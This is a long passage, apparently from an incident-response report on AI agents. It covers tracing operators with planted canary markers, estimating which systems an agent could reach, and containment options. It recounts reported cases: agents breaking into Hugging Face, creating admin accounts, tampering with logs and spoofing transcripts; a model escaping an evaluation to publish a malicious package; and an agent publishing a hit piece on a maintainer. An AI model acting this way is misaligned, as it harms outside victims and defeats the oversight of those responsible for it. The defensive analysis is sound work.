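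1. The authority places a marker. After the victim reports the harm, the authority works out what the agent reads, chooses one or more distinctive signals at random, keeps the choice secret and puts them into that content. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the marker there, with an alert that goes off when something reads it.
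2. The authority asks the vendors. It notes when the agent read the marker, adds a margin for delays and clock differences, and sends the marker and this narrow time window to each vendor that takes part.
3. Each vendor searches its logs. It checks only the sessions that were active in the window, counts how many of the chosen signals each contains, and ranks those that reach a set threshold.
4. The vendor acts on the result. It can warn, slow down or suspend an account itself, or give the candidates to the authority for investigation or legal process.

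Security people call a planted marker like this a canary. The simplest is an exact string, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. Ordinary software can lose the string, for example when it summarises a page or mistranscribes a code spoken on the phone. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic. Many sessions will share any one feature, so the authority plants several and the vendor looks for sessions with that combination.

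Suppose the storage firm adds a unique code to the confirmation its server returns after each upload. If the analyst's program passes the confirmation to the model, the code will appear in the vendor's log beside the account that her old department pays for. If the program just checks that the upload succeeded and discards the text, the vendor will find nothing, because the code never reached the model. A program can copy a lot of files this way without the model reading any of them.

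A successful search would identify a department whose head has never heard of the agent. Identifying the department is still useful because the vendor can block the account or contact her.

The protocol needs no cooperation from the operator, but it assumes that the vendor is honest, keeps the text of model calls long enough to search it, and doesn't tell the operator about the request.

### Results in three settings

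Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. A language model wrote the 200,000 conversations, each twelve turns long. The researchers planted markers drawn from 30 writing patterns, rewriting one user turn for each marker. The web test used 10,000 real pages with markers and about 200,000 without. In the hacking exercises, an agent built on a small open model tried to solve fifteen purpose-built puzzles, and the researchers searched its sessions.

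Searching for exact strings worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. It recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the hacking exercises. Some strings were lost because web pages often pass through other software before they reach a model. Chocron and colleagues report that visible markers still got through in more than 60% of cases when a language model had first condensed the page.

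Features based on meaning gave less certain results. The table shows a looser and a stricter setting for each type of material, and the last column shows how many errors to expect in a search of 100,000 unmarked sessions.

| Material | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | False matches per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
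| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| Hacking exercises | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1,800 |

Some of the detection rates may be too high. In the web and hacking tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which gave the detector more text to work with, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare texts of equal length. The error rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions, so a single false match moves it by about 0.7 percentage points. The researchers timed the exact-string search on at most 13,000 documents. Search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, but no vendor has shown that the method works on its own live logs.

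An operator who wants to avoid tracing can fairly easily defeat matching on exact strings. Features based on meaning are more robust, but deliberate evasion still reduced detection, slightly for web pages and severely for conversations at the looser setting. Evasion also tends to make the agent worse at its job, because the features carry information it needs. The method is therefore most dependable against careless operators, who are also the most likely to cooperate once found.

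### How many innocent sessions match by chance

Suppose an authority plants six features, each of which can take ten equally likely values, and the features are independent of one another. An unrelated session matches all six with probability (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. The expected number of chance matches in a search of 100,000 sessions is therefore

100,000 × (1/10)⁶ = 0.1.

Ten such searches would turn up about one innocent session between them.

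This result depends on how strict the match is. If the vendor accepts at least five of the six features, in case one is lost in transit, the probability that an innocent session matches rises to 6 × (1/10)⁵ × (9/10) + (1/10)⁶, or 0.000055. The same search would then return 5.5 innocent sessions on average.

Chocron and colleagues measured far higher error rates. Even the lowest amounts to 200 false matches per 100,000 sessions, 2,000 times the figure in the idealised case. Their features are either present or absent, and many are common, so each one rules out fewer sessions than a feature with ten values would, and the detector also makes mistakes.

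Features also tend to occur together, so you can't calculate their combined rate from their individual rates alone. Chocron and colleagues measure the combined rate instead of assuming independence.

Their data suggest that it matters a great deal whether the features occur independently. In the hacking exercises, the detector found an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible features (22.5%) in an unmarked session. If every feature occurred independently at that rate, a given set of seven would appear by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked sessions. The measured rate was 1,800 per 100,000. Part of the gap may come from the small sample, in which the same fifteen puzzles kept recurring, but an authority that assumed independence could badly underestimate the risk of accusing the wrong person.

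Searching for an exact string, such as a standard random identifier, avoids false matches in practice because there are around 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. An authority should use an exact string wherever it can, and treat a match on meaning as a lead to follow up. If a vendor suspended the accounts behind 201 sessions when only one session involved the agent, it would do more damage than many misbehaving agents do.

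A second search with new features would shorten the list. If errors in the two searches were independent, about 0.4 unrelated sessions per 100,000 would match both times at the stricter conversation setting, but the right session would match both times only about 62% of the time. Independence is again doubtful, since a session that resembles one set of markers may well resemble the next.

### Identifiers that other parties can see

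*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes that agents carry identifiers. At a minimum, an identifier distinguishes one running agent from another. It can also lead to information such as a certificate about the agent's properties, or to the person or company legally responsible for the agent. The paper calls the link to a responsible party "identity binding" and suggests building it on existing login systems such as OpenID, a standard that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another.

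Existing identifiers are a poor way to trace an agent to its operator. An access token shows which account was used to get into a system, but anyone who holds the token can use it. The agents at Hugging Face used other people's credentials, which pointed to users who had nothing to do with the intrusion. An IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network, shows only where traffic came from. At Hugging Face, the traffic often came from a machine whose owner wasn't involved. Several agents can also share one address, and a cloud company may give the address to a different customer the next day.

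If the analyst's agent had carried an identifier, the storage firm could have used it at 02:14 to look up the company behind the agent, without planting a marker or asking several vendors. The identifier would need a digital signature that the firm could check, because otherwise one agent could present another's identifier.

Identifiers probably wouldn't have helped much at Hugging Face. An agent that has left its intended bounds may not show its identifier, and if it acts through someone else's machine, its requests may bypass the program that normally attaches the identifier. A service could reject any agent without one, but it would first have to distinguish unlabelled agents from people and ordinary scripts. Identifiers are better suited to agents that cause trouble by mistake while their software works as designed.

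Agent identifiers create a privacy problem. If an agent showed the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and learn what its user reads, buys and asks about. If anyone could trace the identifier to a legal name, people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist researching a company or a patient looking up a disease, would lose it.

Disclosure on request removes much of this problem. The identifier can be a meaningless code, different for each service, while the organisation that issued it keeps the name and reveals it only to someone entitled to ask. Number plates work roughly this way, since any bystander can write one down but needs the registry to match it to a name. The protocol from Chocron and colleagues exposes even less in everyday use, because ordinary operators show nothing and the search takes place inside the vendor, which doesn't give the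 authority the contents of unrelated sessions.

That addresses the worry about websites better than the worry about the authorities entitled to request a trace. An authority could put a marker in a leaked document and find out whose agent had read it. Because the vendor keeps the request secret from the operator, a journalist identified this way wouldn't know to object. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to authenticate requests, limit their number, record them for audit and review each match before acting. These safeguards depend heavily on who counts as an authority, and a platform's abuse team faces much less outside scrutiny than a court does. The vendor must also keep the text of its customers' calls, which some customers would prefer it to delete.

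### Self-hosted models and agents that have stopped

Chocron and colleagues leave out agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because no vendor has logs to search. The authority can sometimes trace an agent that uses a freely downloadable model, since many operators run these models through a hosting company that keeps logs by account. But the authority often can't tell which kind of agent it faces. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whether the intruding agents used a hosted model, so it would have learned little even if every vendor had searched its logs and found nothing.

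OpenAI's agents don't fit neatly into either group, because OpenAI ran its own models for its own test. A vendor that searched only its customers' accounts would have missed them, so any agreement with vendors should also cover their internal tests.

An identifier doesn't depend on a vendor, so a self-hosted agent can carry one. But its operator has to be willing to add it or need access to services that require it.

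An agent that has stopped can't read a new marker. However, Chocron and colleagues' definition of an exact marker includes any long passage of the agent's input that is unique within the time window. A victim could therefore search its own records for something it had already sent to the agent, such as an error message with a unique request number, and have the authority ask vendors to search their logs for it. This works only if the victim kept a copy and the request reaches the vendor before it deletes its log.

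The stolen credentials served much the same purpose on 20 July, because they were unique strings from Hugging Face that turned up in files OpenAI was examining. In principle, Hugging Face could have sent the cancelled credentials to the main vendors on 16 July and asked each to search for them. That might have saved four days, if OpenAI had also searched its internal tests.

Identifiers are easier to use after an agent has stopped. The victim only needs to have recorded the identifier at the time, and the issuer needs to have kept the name on file.

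### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the code of Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, closed the proposal. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him by name. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had apparently written the post.

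The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent stayed active and that nobody claimed it for days. Shambaugh still described it as "of unknown ownership" in a later post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment".

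The post and the GitHub account were public, so the basic events are well documented. The details of the setup are harder to confirm because they come from the anonymous operator, who described running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switching between models from several providers. According to a copy of Shambaugh's post on Longterm Wiki, this meant that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after it published the attack.

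A planted marker could well have worked here, and six days would probably have been long enough. The agent read and answered replies on GitHub, so GitHub could have acted as the authority and posted a comment containing a unique code. The agent's answer would have shown roughly when it read the comment. Switching between providers would not have defeated the search, because GitHub could have asked each provider to look for the code and needed only one match to find an account. If the provider that handled the comment had refused to take part, GitHub could have tried again with another comment.

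GitHub would then have had to decide whether an insulting article justified the search. A vendor might reasonably suspend the account for harassment but refuse to name its holder without a legal order. Even with an order, the name on the account might be false. Shambaugh had two separate aims, to stop the agent and to find out who was responsible, and the protocol is better suited to stopping the agent.

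The agent's account name showed that the same agent had proposed the code and replied with the attack, but it did not identify the operator. The operator had given the agent separate accounts to protect their own personal data, so they would have been unlikely to volunteer a link to their identity. GitHub could require such a link for every agent and disclose it only on request, if it could reliably tell agents from human programmers who use a pseudonym. In February, Shambaugh learned how the agent worked only because its operator decided to explain, and the operator still did not give a name.

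## Scope of impact: what the agent could reach and what it did

After six hours the responder knows which department the agent belongs to, but the export is the only thing she has seen it do. The agent may also have used the same login elsewhere, changed records or found other passwords.

Reach is every system the agent could open with its own credentials or with others it could pick up along the way. Contact is the systems it actually used or exchanged data with. Harm is what it did there, such as copying or deleting records. Downstream effects occur when other people or programs use something the agent changed, sent or published. The scope of impact is the systems, data and people the agent affected, including harm and downstream effects but not reach the agent never used.

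| Level | Questions for the responder | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which systems could the agent's credentials open at the time? Which further credentials could it have read there? | Where to look, and which credentials to replace |
| Contact | Which of those systems did it use, when, and through which login? | Which systems to examine closely |
| Harm | What did it read, copy, change, delete or make unavailable, and whose data was it? | What to repair and whom to notify |
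| Downstream effect | Who has since used something the agent changed, sent or published? | Whom else to warn |

An agent can reach far more systems than it compromises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that left its intended bounds, scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. Notifying every organisation the model contacted would have alarmed thousands of them, nearly all unnecessarily.

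### How to compute reach

The systems that the first login opens are only the start. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that exposed service credentials did most of the work at Hugging Face once the agents could run code there. A responder therefore has to follow the credentials from system to system:

1. List every credential the agent holds, as far as anyone knows, including any accounts it created for itself.
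2. List every system those credentials open.
3. Search those systems for passwords, keys and tokens that the agent could have read, and add them to the list of credentials.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

Let Sₙ be the set of systems found after round n. Then Sₙ₊₁ is Sₙ plus every system that a secret readable in Sₙ can open. The agent's reach is the first Sₙ for which Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ. The process always ends because the number of systems is finite.

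In the 02:00 case, the service account can access 12 systems. None of the four programs needs all of them, but nobody removed the permissions that older scripts had used. The responder's colleagues search the 12 systems and find stored secrets, including a password in a backup program's settings, that give access to 9 more. The secrets in those 9 give access only to systems already counted, so the agent could reach 12 + 9 = 21 systems.

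The search for what the agent could reach has to use the permissions each credential actually has, which may be wider than anyone intended. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company, a configuration error had given one shared credential at Hugging Face administrator rights over several groups of servers. A single stored secret can also add many credentials to the list to check. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the agents obtained one containing 136 keys.

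Some credentials can create others, so the responder has to count everything they could have created. During its clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had set up. A list of the company's official accounts would have missed all of them.

Other safeguards can also limit what an agent can reach. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that network restrictions blocked the agents' attempts to connect to the site's main production database. A responder can rule out a system on this basis only after confirming that the restriction was in force at the time of the incident. Likewise, a password that has since been changed still counts as part of the agent's reach if it worked during the incident.

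The result is an upper limit only for an agent that logs in with credentials. An agent that can also break into systems without them, as the agents at Hugging Face did, may exceed it. The analyst's agent writes summaries and shows no sign of breaking in anywhere, so 21 is a reasonable upper limit for it.

### Between 2 and 9 systems

Logs exist for 17 of the 21 systems. They show that somebody used the service account, or one of the stored secrets, on 5 of the 17.

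Network records link the agent's server to two of those five systems, the customer database and a document archive, and the agent copied files from both. The other three systems sit behind a shared gateway that replaces the sender's address with its own, so their logs contain only the account name. The company's three scripts could also have connected to those systems as part of their normal work.

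| Systems | Number | Did the agent affect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact traced to the agent's server | 2 | Yes |
| Contact through the shared account, program unknown | 3 | Possibly |
| No logs | 4 | Possibly |
| Logs show no contact | 12 | No, if the logs are complete |

The agent affected at least 2 systems and at most 9 (2 + 3 + 4). The upper figure includes every system the agent may have opened that nobody has examined yet.

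The responder can narrow the range by asking the scripts' owners for run records. If the invoice script's record accounts for every logged contact with one of the three disputed systems, the maximum falls to 8. Knowing that the script was due to run at about that time isn't enough, because the agent could have connected in the same few minutes. For the four systems without logs, she can compare the current data with the last backup, which may reveal changes but can't show whether the agent read anything.

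The company should repair the two systems immediately and replace the credentials for all nine. Hugging Face did something similar in July, when it replaced the credentials it knew the intrusion had affected and then began replacing others as a precaution.

The number of systems is a poor measure of how bad the incident is. The customer database may hold records on every customer the company has, while the other eight systems hold hardly any personal data. The responder should therefore estimate the number of people affected separately. The count of 21 also covers only systems inside the company. It leaves out the file-storage service, which now has a copy of the records, and the model vendor, whose logs may contain some of them.

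### What widens the range

If each of the four programs had its own login, the responder would know which of the three disputed contacts were the agent's. Only the four systems without logs would remain in doubt, so the gap between the minimum and maximum number of systems the agent reached would shrink from seven to four. Sharing logins is common even at companies that build AI. OpenAI says that until early July, many of its research workloads used the same credential for an internal software store.

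Expired logs make the scope of impact even harder to establish. Suppose the company's logs go back 30 days, but the analyst's agent has been running for months. The company can rule out the 12 systems that seemed safe only for those 30 days. Before that, the agent could have affected as many as 21 systems, so the estimate of "between 2 and 9" applies only to the last month. The export at 02:00 set off the alert, but it may not have been the first harmful action.

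Investigators can create the same problem by choosing a short period to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's report also says that in May, agents in an unrelated workload used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, so leaving it out may be right, but a count of everything OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face would have to include it.

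When an agent uses sub-agents or cooperates with other agents, responders have more records to search, because each agent's record covers only its own actions. The public first heard that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the figure later rose to roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents also posted credentials on a shared message board, so a responder working out what any one agent could reach would have had to include every credential the others had posted. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests using activity logs to model how a malfunction might spread through a network of agents, but the model would be only as complete as the logs.

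An agent that keeps notes between sessions can read a password on Monday and use it on Friday. Friday's log would show a successful login with no sign of where the password came from. The notes may also contain copies of customer data that somebody has to find and delete. Data can also pass between otherwise unconnected agents. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access.

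Anything the agent altered or published can keep causing harm after the agent stops. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software image in an internal store with one of their own. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other program had fetched or run the new image. At Hugging Face, the agents copied some private data into public datasets, where other people could have downloaded it. Responders therefore need download records for the altered or published files as well as the agent's own records.

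### A package that ran on 15 systems

Anthropic's model Mythos 5 left its intended bounds during an evaluation and published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. When Anthropic reviewed its records in July 2026, it found that the package had run on 15 real systems during that hour.

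One of the 15 was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model had no information about the company before the package sent back the company's credentials, which the model then used to get into more of the company's systems.

A responder who worked out the model's reach from its credentials would not have predicted any of this. Before the package ran, the model had an email account and a PyPI account, neither of which gives access to a security company's scanner. Once it had the stolen credentials, it could also reach whatever they gave access to. The responder would then have to repeat the calculation inside another company, which she can't do without that company's help.

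The figure of 15 is safest to read as a minimum. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the number. If it counted the systems that reported back to the model, it would have missed any that ran the package without an internet connection. Somebody may also have saved a copy of the package during that hour and run it later.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. None of the affected organisations had reported a problem. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

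The July review did not find every incident. According to the security firm Security Arsenal (2026), Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January. The review may have missed that run or never covered it. Either way, the organisations involved went without a warning for about eight months.

### The evidence an investigator needs

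*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the records that developers and deployers should keep for investigators. The paper is mainly about why incidents happen, but much of the same evidence helps to establish scope.

- Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and of the program around it. They should carry times and identifiers for the session and component.
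- Tool information covers what the agent tried to do with each tool, what data came back, and any errors. It also includes how the agent gained access, for instance with a user's login or an account it had opened itself, and the state of the tool before and after.
- System documentation and access include the exact model and version, the settings, and a log of changes. These mostly help investigators reproduce the incident, but a change log can also show when the agent first got a particular tool, and so when its reach grew.

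Even complete activity logs can leave gaps. For example, Ezell and colleagues note that the log of an agent using a web browser may not show whether somebody agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. The user may have some of the missing information, such as which accounts the agent had permission to use.

The responder at 02:00 has little of this. The analyst's program kept no logs, so the best record of what the agent was doing is the model vendor's logs, which the vendor may soon delete. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the vendor stored nothing. They recommend that companies keep these records longer when an incident needs further investigation. The department head who pays for the account should ask the vendor to preserve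 its logs on the first day, even if nobody has time to read them yet.

Logs contain customers' personal data, so keeping all of them for longer means more sensitive data to protect. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where an agent does riskier work or has access to sensitive tools, such as accounts that can make purchases. They also suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs and that investigators be able to request the full ones. This seems a sensible compromise, though the analyst's agent might have counted as low-risk until it exported the records.

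### Why an agent's own account needs checking

Asking the agent what it did could save hours, but the responder still needs to check its answer against other records.

An agent can be wrong about its own effects without trying to deceive anyone. Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation, and when automated scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. If someone had asked it at the time which real systems it had affected, it would probably have said none.

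The reasoning a model writes before it acts is more useful than an answer it gives afterwards, but Ezell and colleagues point out that this reasoning doesn't always match the process that led to the action. Dubach treats both the reasoning and an agent's reports about itself as leads. Agents can also interfere with the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

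An agent's own report of what it did can still help the responder decide where to look. If the analyst's agent reported opening a sixth system, the responder should examine that system straight away. If it reported opening only two, the maximum should stay at nine until logs from the other systems confirm that it didn't open them.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion in detail because it had both the agents' logs and its own. While stopping the agents, its staff retrieved logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base. According to the company's summary, which Schneier reprints, staff worked out which commands the agents had run and matched them with the platform's logs. This let them see what the agents had tried to do and what had happened as a result.

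The agent took about 17,600 actions, in roughly 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze gives the number for each day.

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The total of 17,600 actions measures the agents' activity and is a poor measure of the damage. More than a quarter of the actions, 4,914, came before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Most of the 17,600 failed, according to a Hugging Face passage that Forlini quotes. The total is also a minimum, since it includes only the actions that investigators could recover.

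The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in it. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding with the help of an AI model that they ran on their own machines. If they had stopped at the plain search, they would have badly underestimated what the agents had taken and could have left the remaining secrets in use.

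The reconstruction also depended on luck, because without the logs from the outside machine, Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own platform's records. The responder in the example is better placed in one respect, because her company rents the server the agent runs on. But if the cloud team deletes the server to stop the export, it may destroy the best evidence of what else the agent did.

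### How the statement of scope changed

Hugging Face and OpenAI revised the public account several times over the next six weeks. Dubach traces many of the changes, and OpenAI added more detail in August.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they said the agents had affected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | A limited set of internal datasets and several credentials; the effect on customers and partners was still under review |
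| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's "production database", from which the agents took test solutions |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | Five datasets holding test solutions, an internal database, records of searches, credentials, groups of servers and some code repositories |
| 28 July | OpenAI | Four accounts on four other services as well, two of which the agents had only read |
| 30 July | Hugging Face | Five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the test; the test's maintainers had no part in running it |
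| 26 August | OpenAI | 41 production workers on which the agents ran code, at least one machine under their full control, and four private code repositories that they downloaded |

The damage inside Hugging Face was wider than the first notice suggested, but later statements also withdrew some claims. The "production database" was an internal one used for datasets, and SOC Prime notes that the agents never reached the main one. The 30 July correction replaced a firm claim that the five datasets held solutions with a more cautious description.

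Dubach argues that revisions like these don't mean the reporting failed, as long as each one is dated. He thinks the 16 July notice was as certain as the evidence allowed. That seems fair, because the notice listed what Hugging Face had confirmed and said that the review of customer data was unfinished. However, Forlini reported that on 29 July the company "quietly" edited its report to clarify that the hosting firm Modal had not been hacked. Dubach links to a public record of some later edits, but anyone who had already read the report would have had little reason to look there.

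The figure of five datasets covers only the customer content that the agents accessed. They also accessed credentials, servers and code. Dubach recommends describing access, modification and publication in separate sentences. The agents accessed some code repositories and had permission to change them, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released.

Even a careful summary can miss the difference between code that was changed and code that was released. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or new branches in its code. Yet OpenAI said in August that an agent had modified a private repository and proposed a change. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted, so the change never reached a release. Dubach says only that nothing unauthorised shipped, which is consistent with both accounts.

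The units can also cause confusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the 41 workers as production servers, but a worker is a running program, and one machine can run several. If a company counts workers one week and machines the next, it could appear to have found new damage or to have understated the damage it had already reported.

Dubach labels each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. In the 02:00 case, the responder could report that the agent had copied files from two systems (confirmed) and that nobody yet knew whether it had used seven others (unknown). She could add that it had probably not contacted the remaining twelve in the past 30 days (assessed), because their logs showed no contact. If the invoice script's records later showed that the agent had not used one of the seven, she would date the correction and keep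 the earlier figure visible.

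## Containment when the owner and the reach are uncertain

A responder can start containment before she knows who owns an agent or what it has affected. Suppose she knows which account is copying customer records and where the files are going. She could have the account disabled or transfers to that destination blocked, but she wouldn't know what else that would stop or whether the agent had another way to continue.

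### Five places to stop an agent

| Where | Who controls it | What may keep running | What evidence may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The operator, or the cloud company that rents out the machine | Sub-agents on other machines, scheduled restarts, other programs that hold the same credentials | The contents of memory, and the disk too if somebody deletes the machine |
| Credentials | Whoever issues them | The program, sessions that are already open, any other logins the agent holds | Usually little, though deleting an account can erase the record of its permissions |
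| Network path | The network team or the cloud company | The program, and anything it does on connections that stay open | Little, though responders no longer see what the agent would have sent |
| Model account | The account holder and the model vendor | The program, its logins, steps it has already started | Possibly the vendor's logs, if closing the account leads to their deletion |
| Systems it acts on | Whoever runs each system | Everything the agent does elsewhere | Traces in the data, if staff restore a backup over them |

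Ending the process, the step most people think of first, is one of the slowest options in the example because the cloud team doesn't find the server until 05:00. The team should then copy the machine's memory and disk before shutting it down. The analyst's program kept no logs, so the machine's memory may hold the company's only record of the instructions the program was following.

Disabling the service account is quicker, but it also stops the invoices. Many systems check a password only when a session starts, so the database team would also have to end any open sessions.

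Blocking the address of the file-storage service would stop the export without affecting the invoices. The agent would still be running with access to the database, so it could delete records or send files somewhere else. Somebody would have to monitor it.

Closing the model account prevents the agent from choosing new steps, but it may not stop a step that has already begun. If the agent wrote a script to copy the records one after another, that script could finish without calling the model again.

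Only the storage firm can do anything about the records that have already left. It could freeze the account that received them, which would prevent further downloads and preserve the files as evidence. The firm may want proof that the request is genuine before it acts against a customer.

In hindsight, the responder's best first step was probably to have the network engineer block the storage address while she asked the storage firm to freeze the account. Neither action required a decision about the invoices, and she could then have looked for the server and the owner with less at risk.

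### Why one stop is often not enough

In July 2026, agents acted outside the scope of their task during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One of them posted public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), later agents found and used these. Ending the first agent's process would not have removed anything it had left on GitHub.

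*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has handled the power to halt machines, warns that a capable agent may find a way around a stop. If responders cut off the agent's access one route at a time, it has time to find another. It is safer to prepare several cuts and make them together, unless the harm is too urgent to wait.

NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises the agency's May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, besides the worry about isolating a single machine, the report lists credential revocation, more detailed monitoring and "authorization-scoped containment" as areas that need more attention. The last means restricting what an agent may do, wherever it is running.

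The report also notes that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so responders may be unable to reproduce an incident later and should collect evidence before they shut anything down. According to MeriTalk, participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is an argument for automatic stops. The report presents the views of people who work in the field and does not measure how well any containment method works. NIST plans further guidance but has set no deadlines.

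*Beyond Zero* (2026), a proposed security design for companies, illustrates how authorization-scoped containment could work. In its hypothetical example, an AI sales agent requests a confidential strategy document. An identity check passes the request because the agent and the employee using it both have valid credentials. A second check compares the document with the employee's job, which covers financial-services customers in one region. If the agent also seems to be taking data out of the company, the system can revoke some or all of the agent's access without touching the machine it runs on.

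This is harder with a shared login, because a restriction on the service account would apply to all four programs. Once the responder knows the address of the agent's server, the database team could refuse connections from that address and keep accepting the scripts' connections. If the programs ran on the same machine, the team couldn't separate them by address.

Sub-agents complicate containment because each may hold its own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts and technical controls under which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. A copied credential would stop working once the revocation reached the system asked to accept it. The proposal depends on outside systems checking for revocations, and it would not cover a password the agent had found in a settings file, because that password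 does not derive from the agent's authority.

### What the October guidance recommends

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 has ten practices in five stages. Two concern the response itself, and National Law Review describes them in some detail.

The first is about evidence. Organisations should keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), saved versions from training, the test environment, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They should also record actions that the controls rejected, since these can show what an agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a related model could share the faults of the one under investigation.

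The second practice is to shut down the activity. The operator should automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and investigate whether they took part. It should also revoke the credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close any route an agent could use to return. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitor failures and tampering as well as unintended activity. This is sensible because an operator that can't see what an agent is doing has little basis for letting it continue.

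These practices suit a laboratory that knows which agents it is running. The company in the example could follow some of them, such as revoking credentials and preserving the server, but it can't pause "similar agents" without knowing what other agents it has. It also has no model weights to preserve.

The chief operating officer of Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the guidance neglects victims. In the recent incidents he lists, none of the outside organisations affected was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also points out that the guidance tells a laboratory to revoke only the credentials "under the organization's control". A laboratory could hardly revoke any others, so victims have to revoke their own tokens and search for whatever the agent left behind, such as new connected applications, changes to code or notes for other agents.

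Victims may also learn of an incident too late to do this well. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, according to the same article, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. With that retention period, a victim in the Australian case would have had six days to save the earliest records, and the companies in the Google case could have lost theirs before they knew what to look for.

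The criticism is fair but needs some qualification. The guidance does tell laboratories to notify affected parties, including those that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. It also refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes. A victim can use ordinary incident-response guidance for much of the rest, because from its side the event is an intrusion. The TechRadar article itself advises victims to report it as one.

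In May, CISA (2026) and partner agencies, including those of four allied countries, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which gives ordinary deployers some guidance. According to a National Law Review article, it recommends more than 100 practices, including updates to incident-response procedures. But advice on adopting agents carefully is of limited use to a company that discovers it has already adopted one without knowing.

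### Whether to stop first or find the owner first

The owner of an agent might be able to tell the responder that an export is legitimate, but finding the owner takes time. Let p be the chance that the activity is harmful, h the harm per hour, t the hours needed to find the owner, and c the cost of a mistaken stop. Waiting costs p × h × t on average, and stopping costs (1 − p) × c. The responder should stop first when

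p × h × t > (1 − p) × c.

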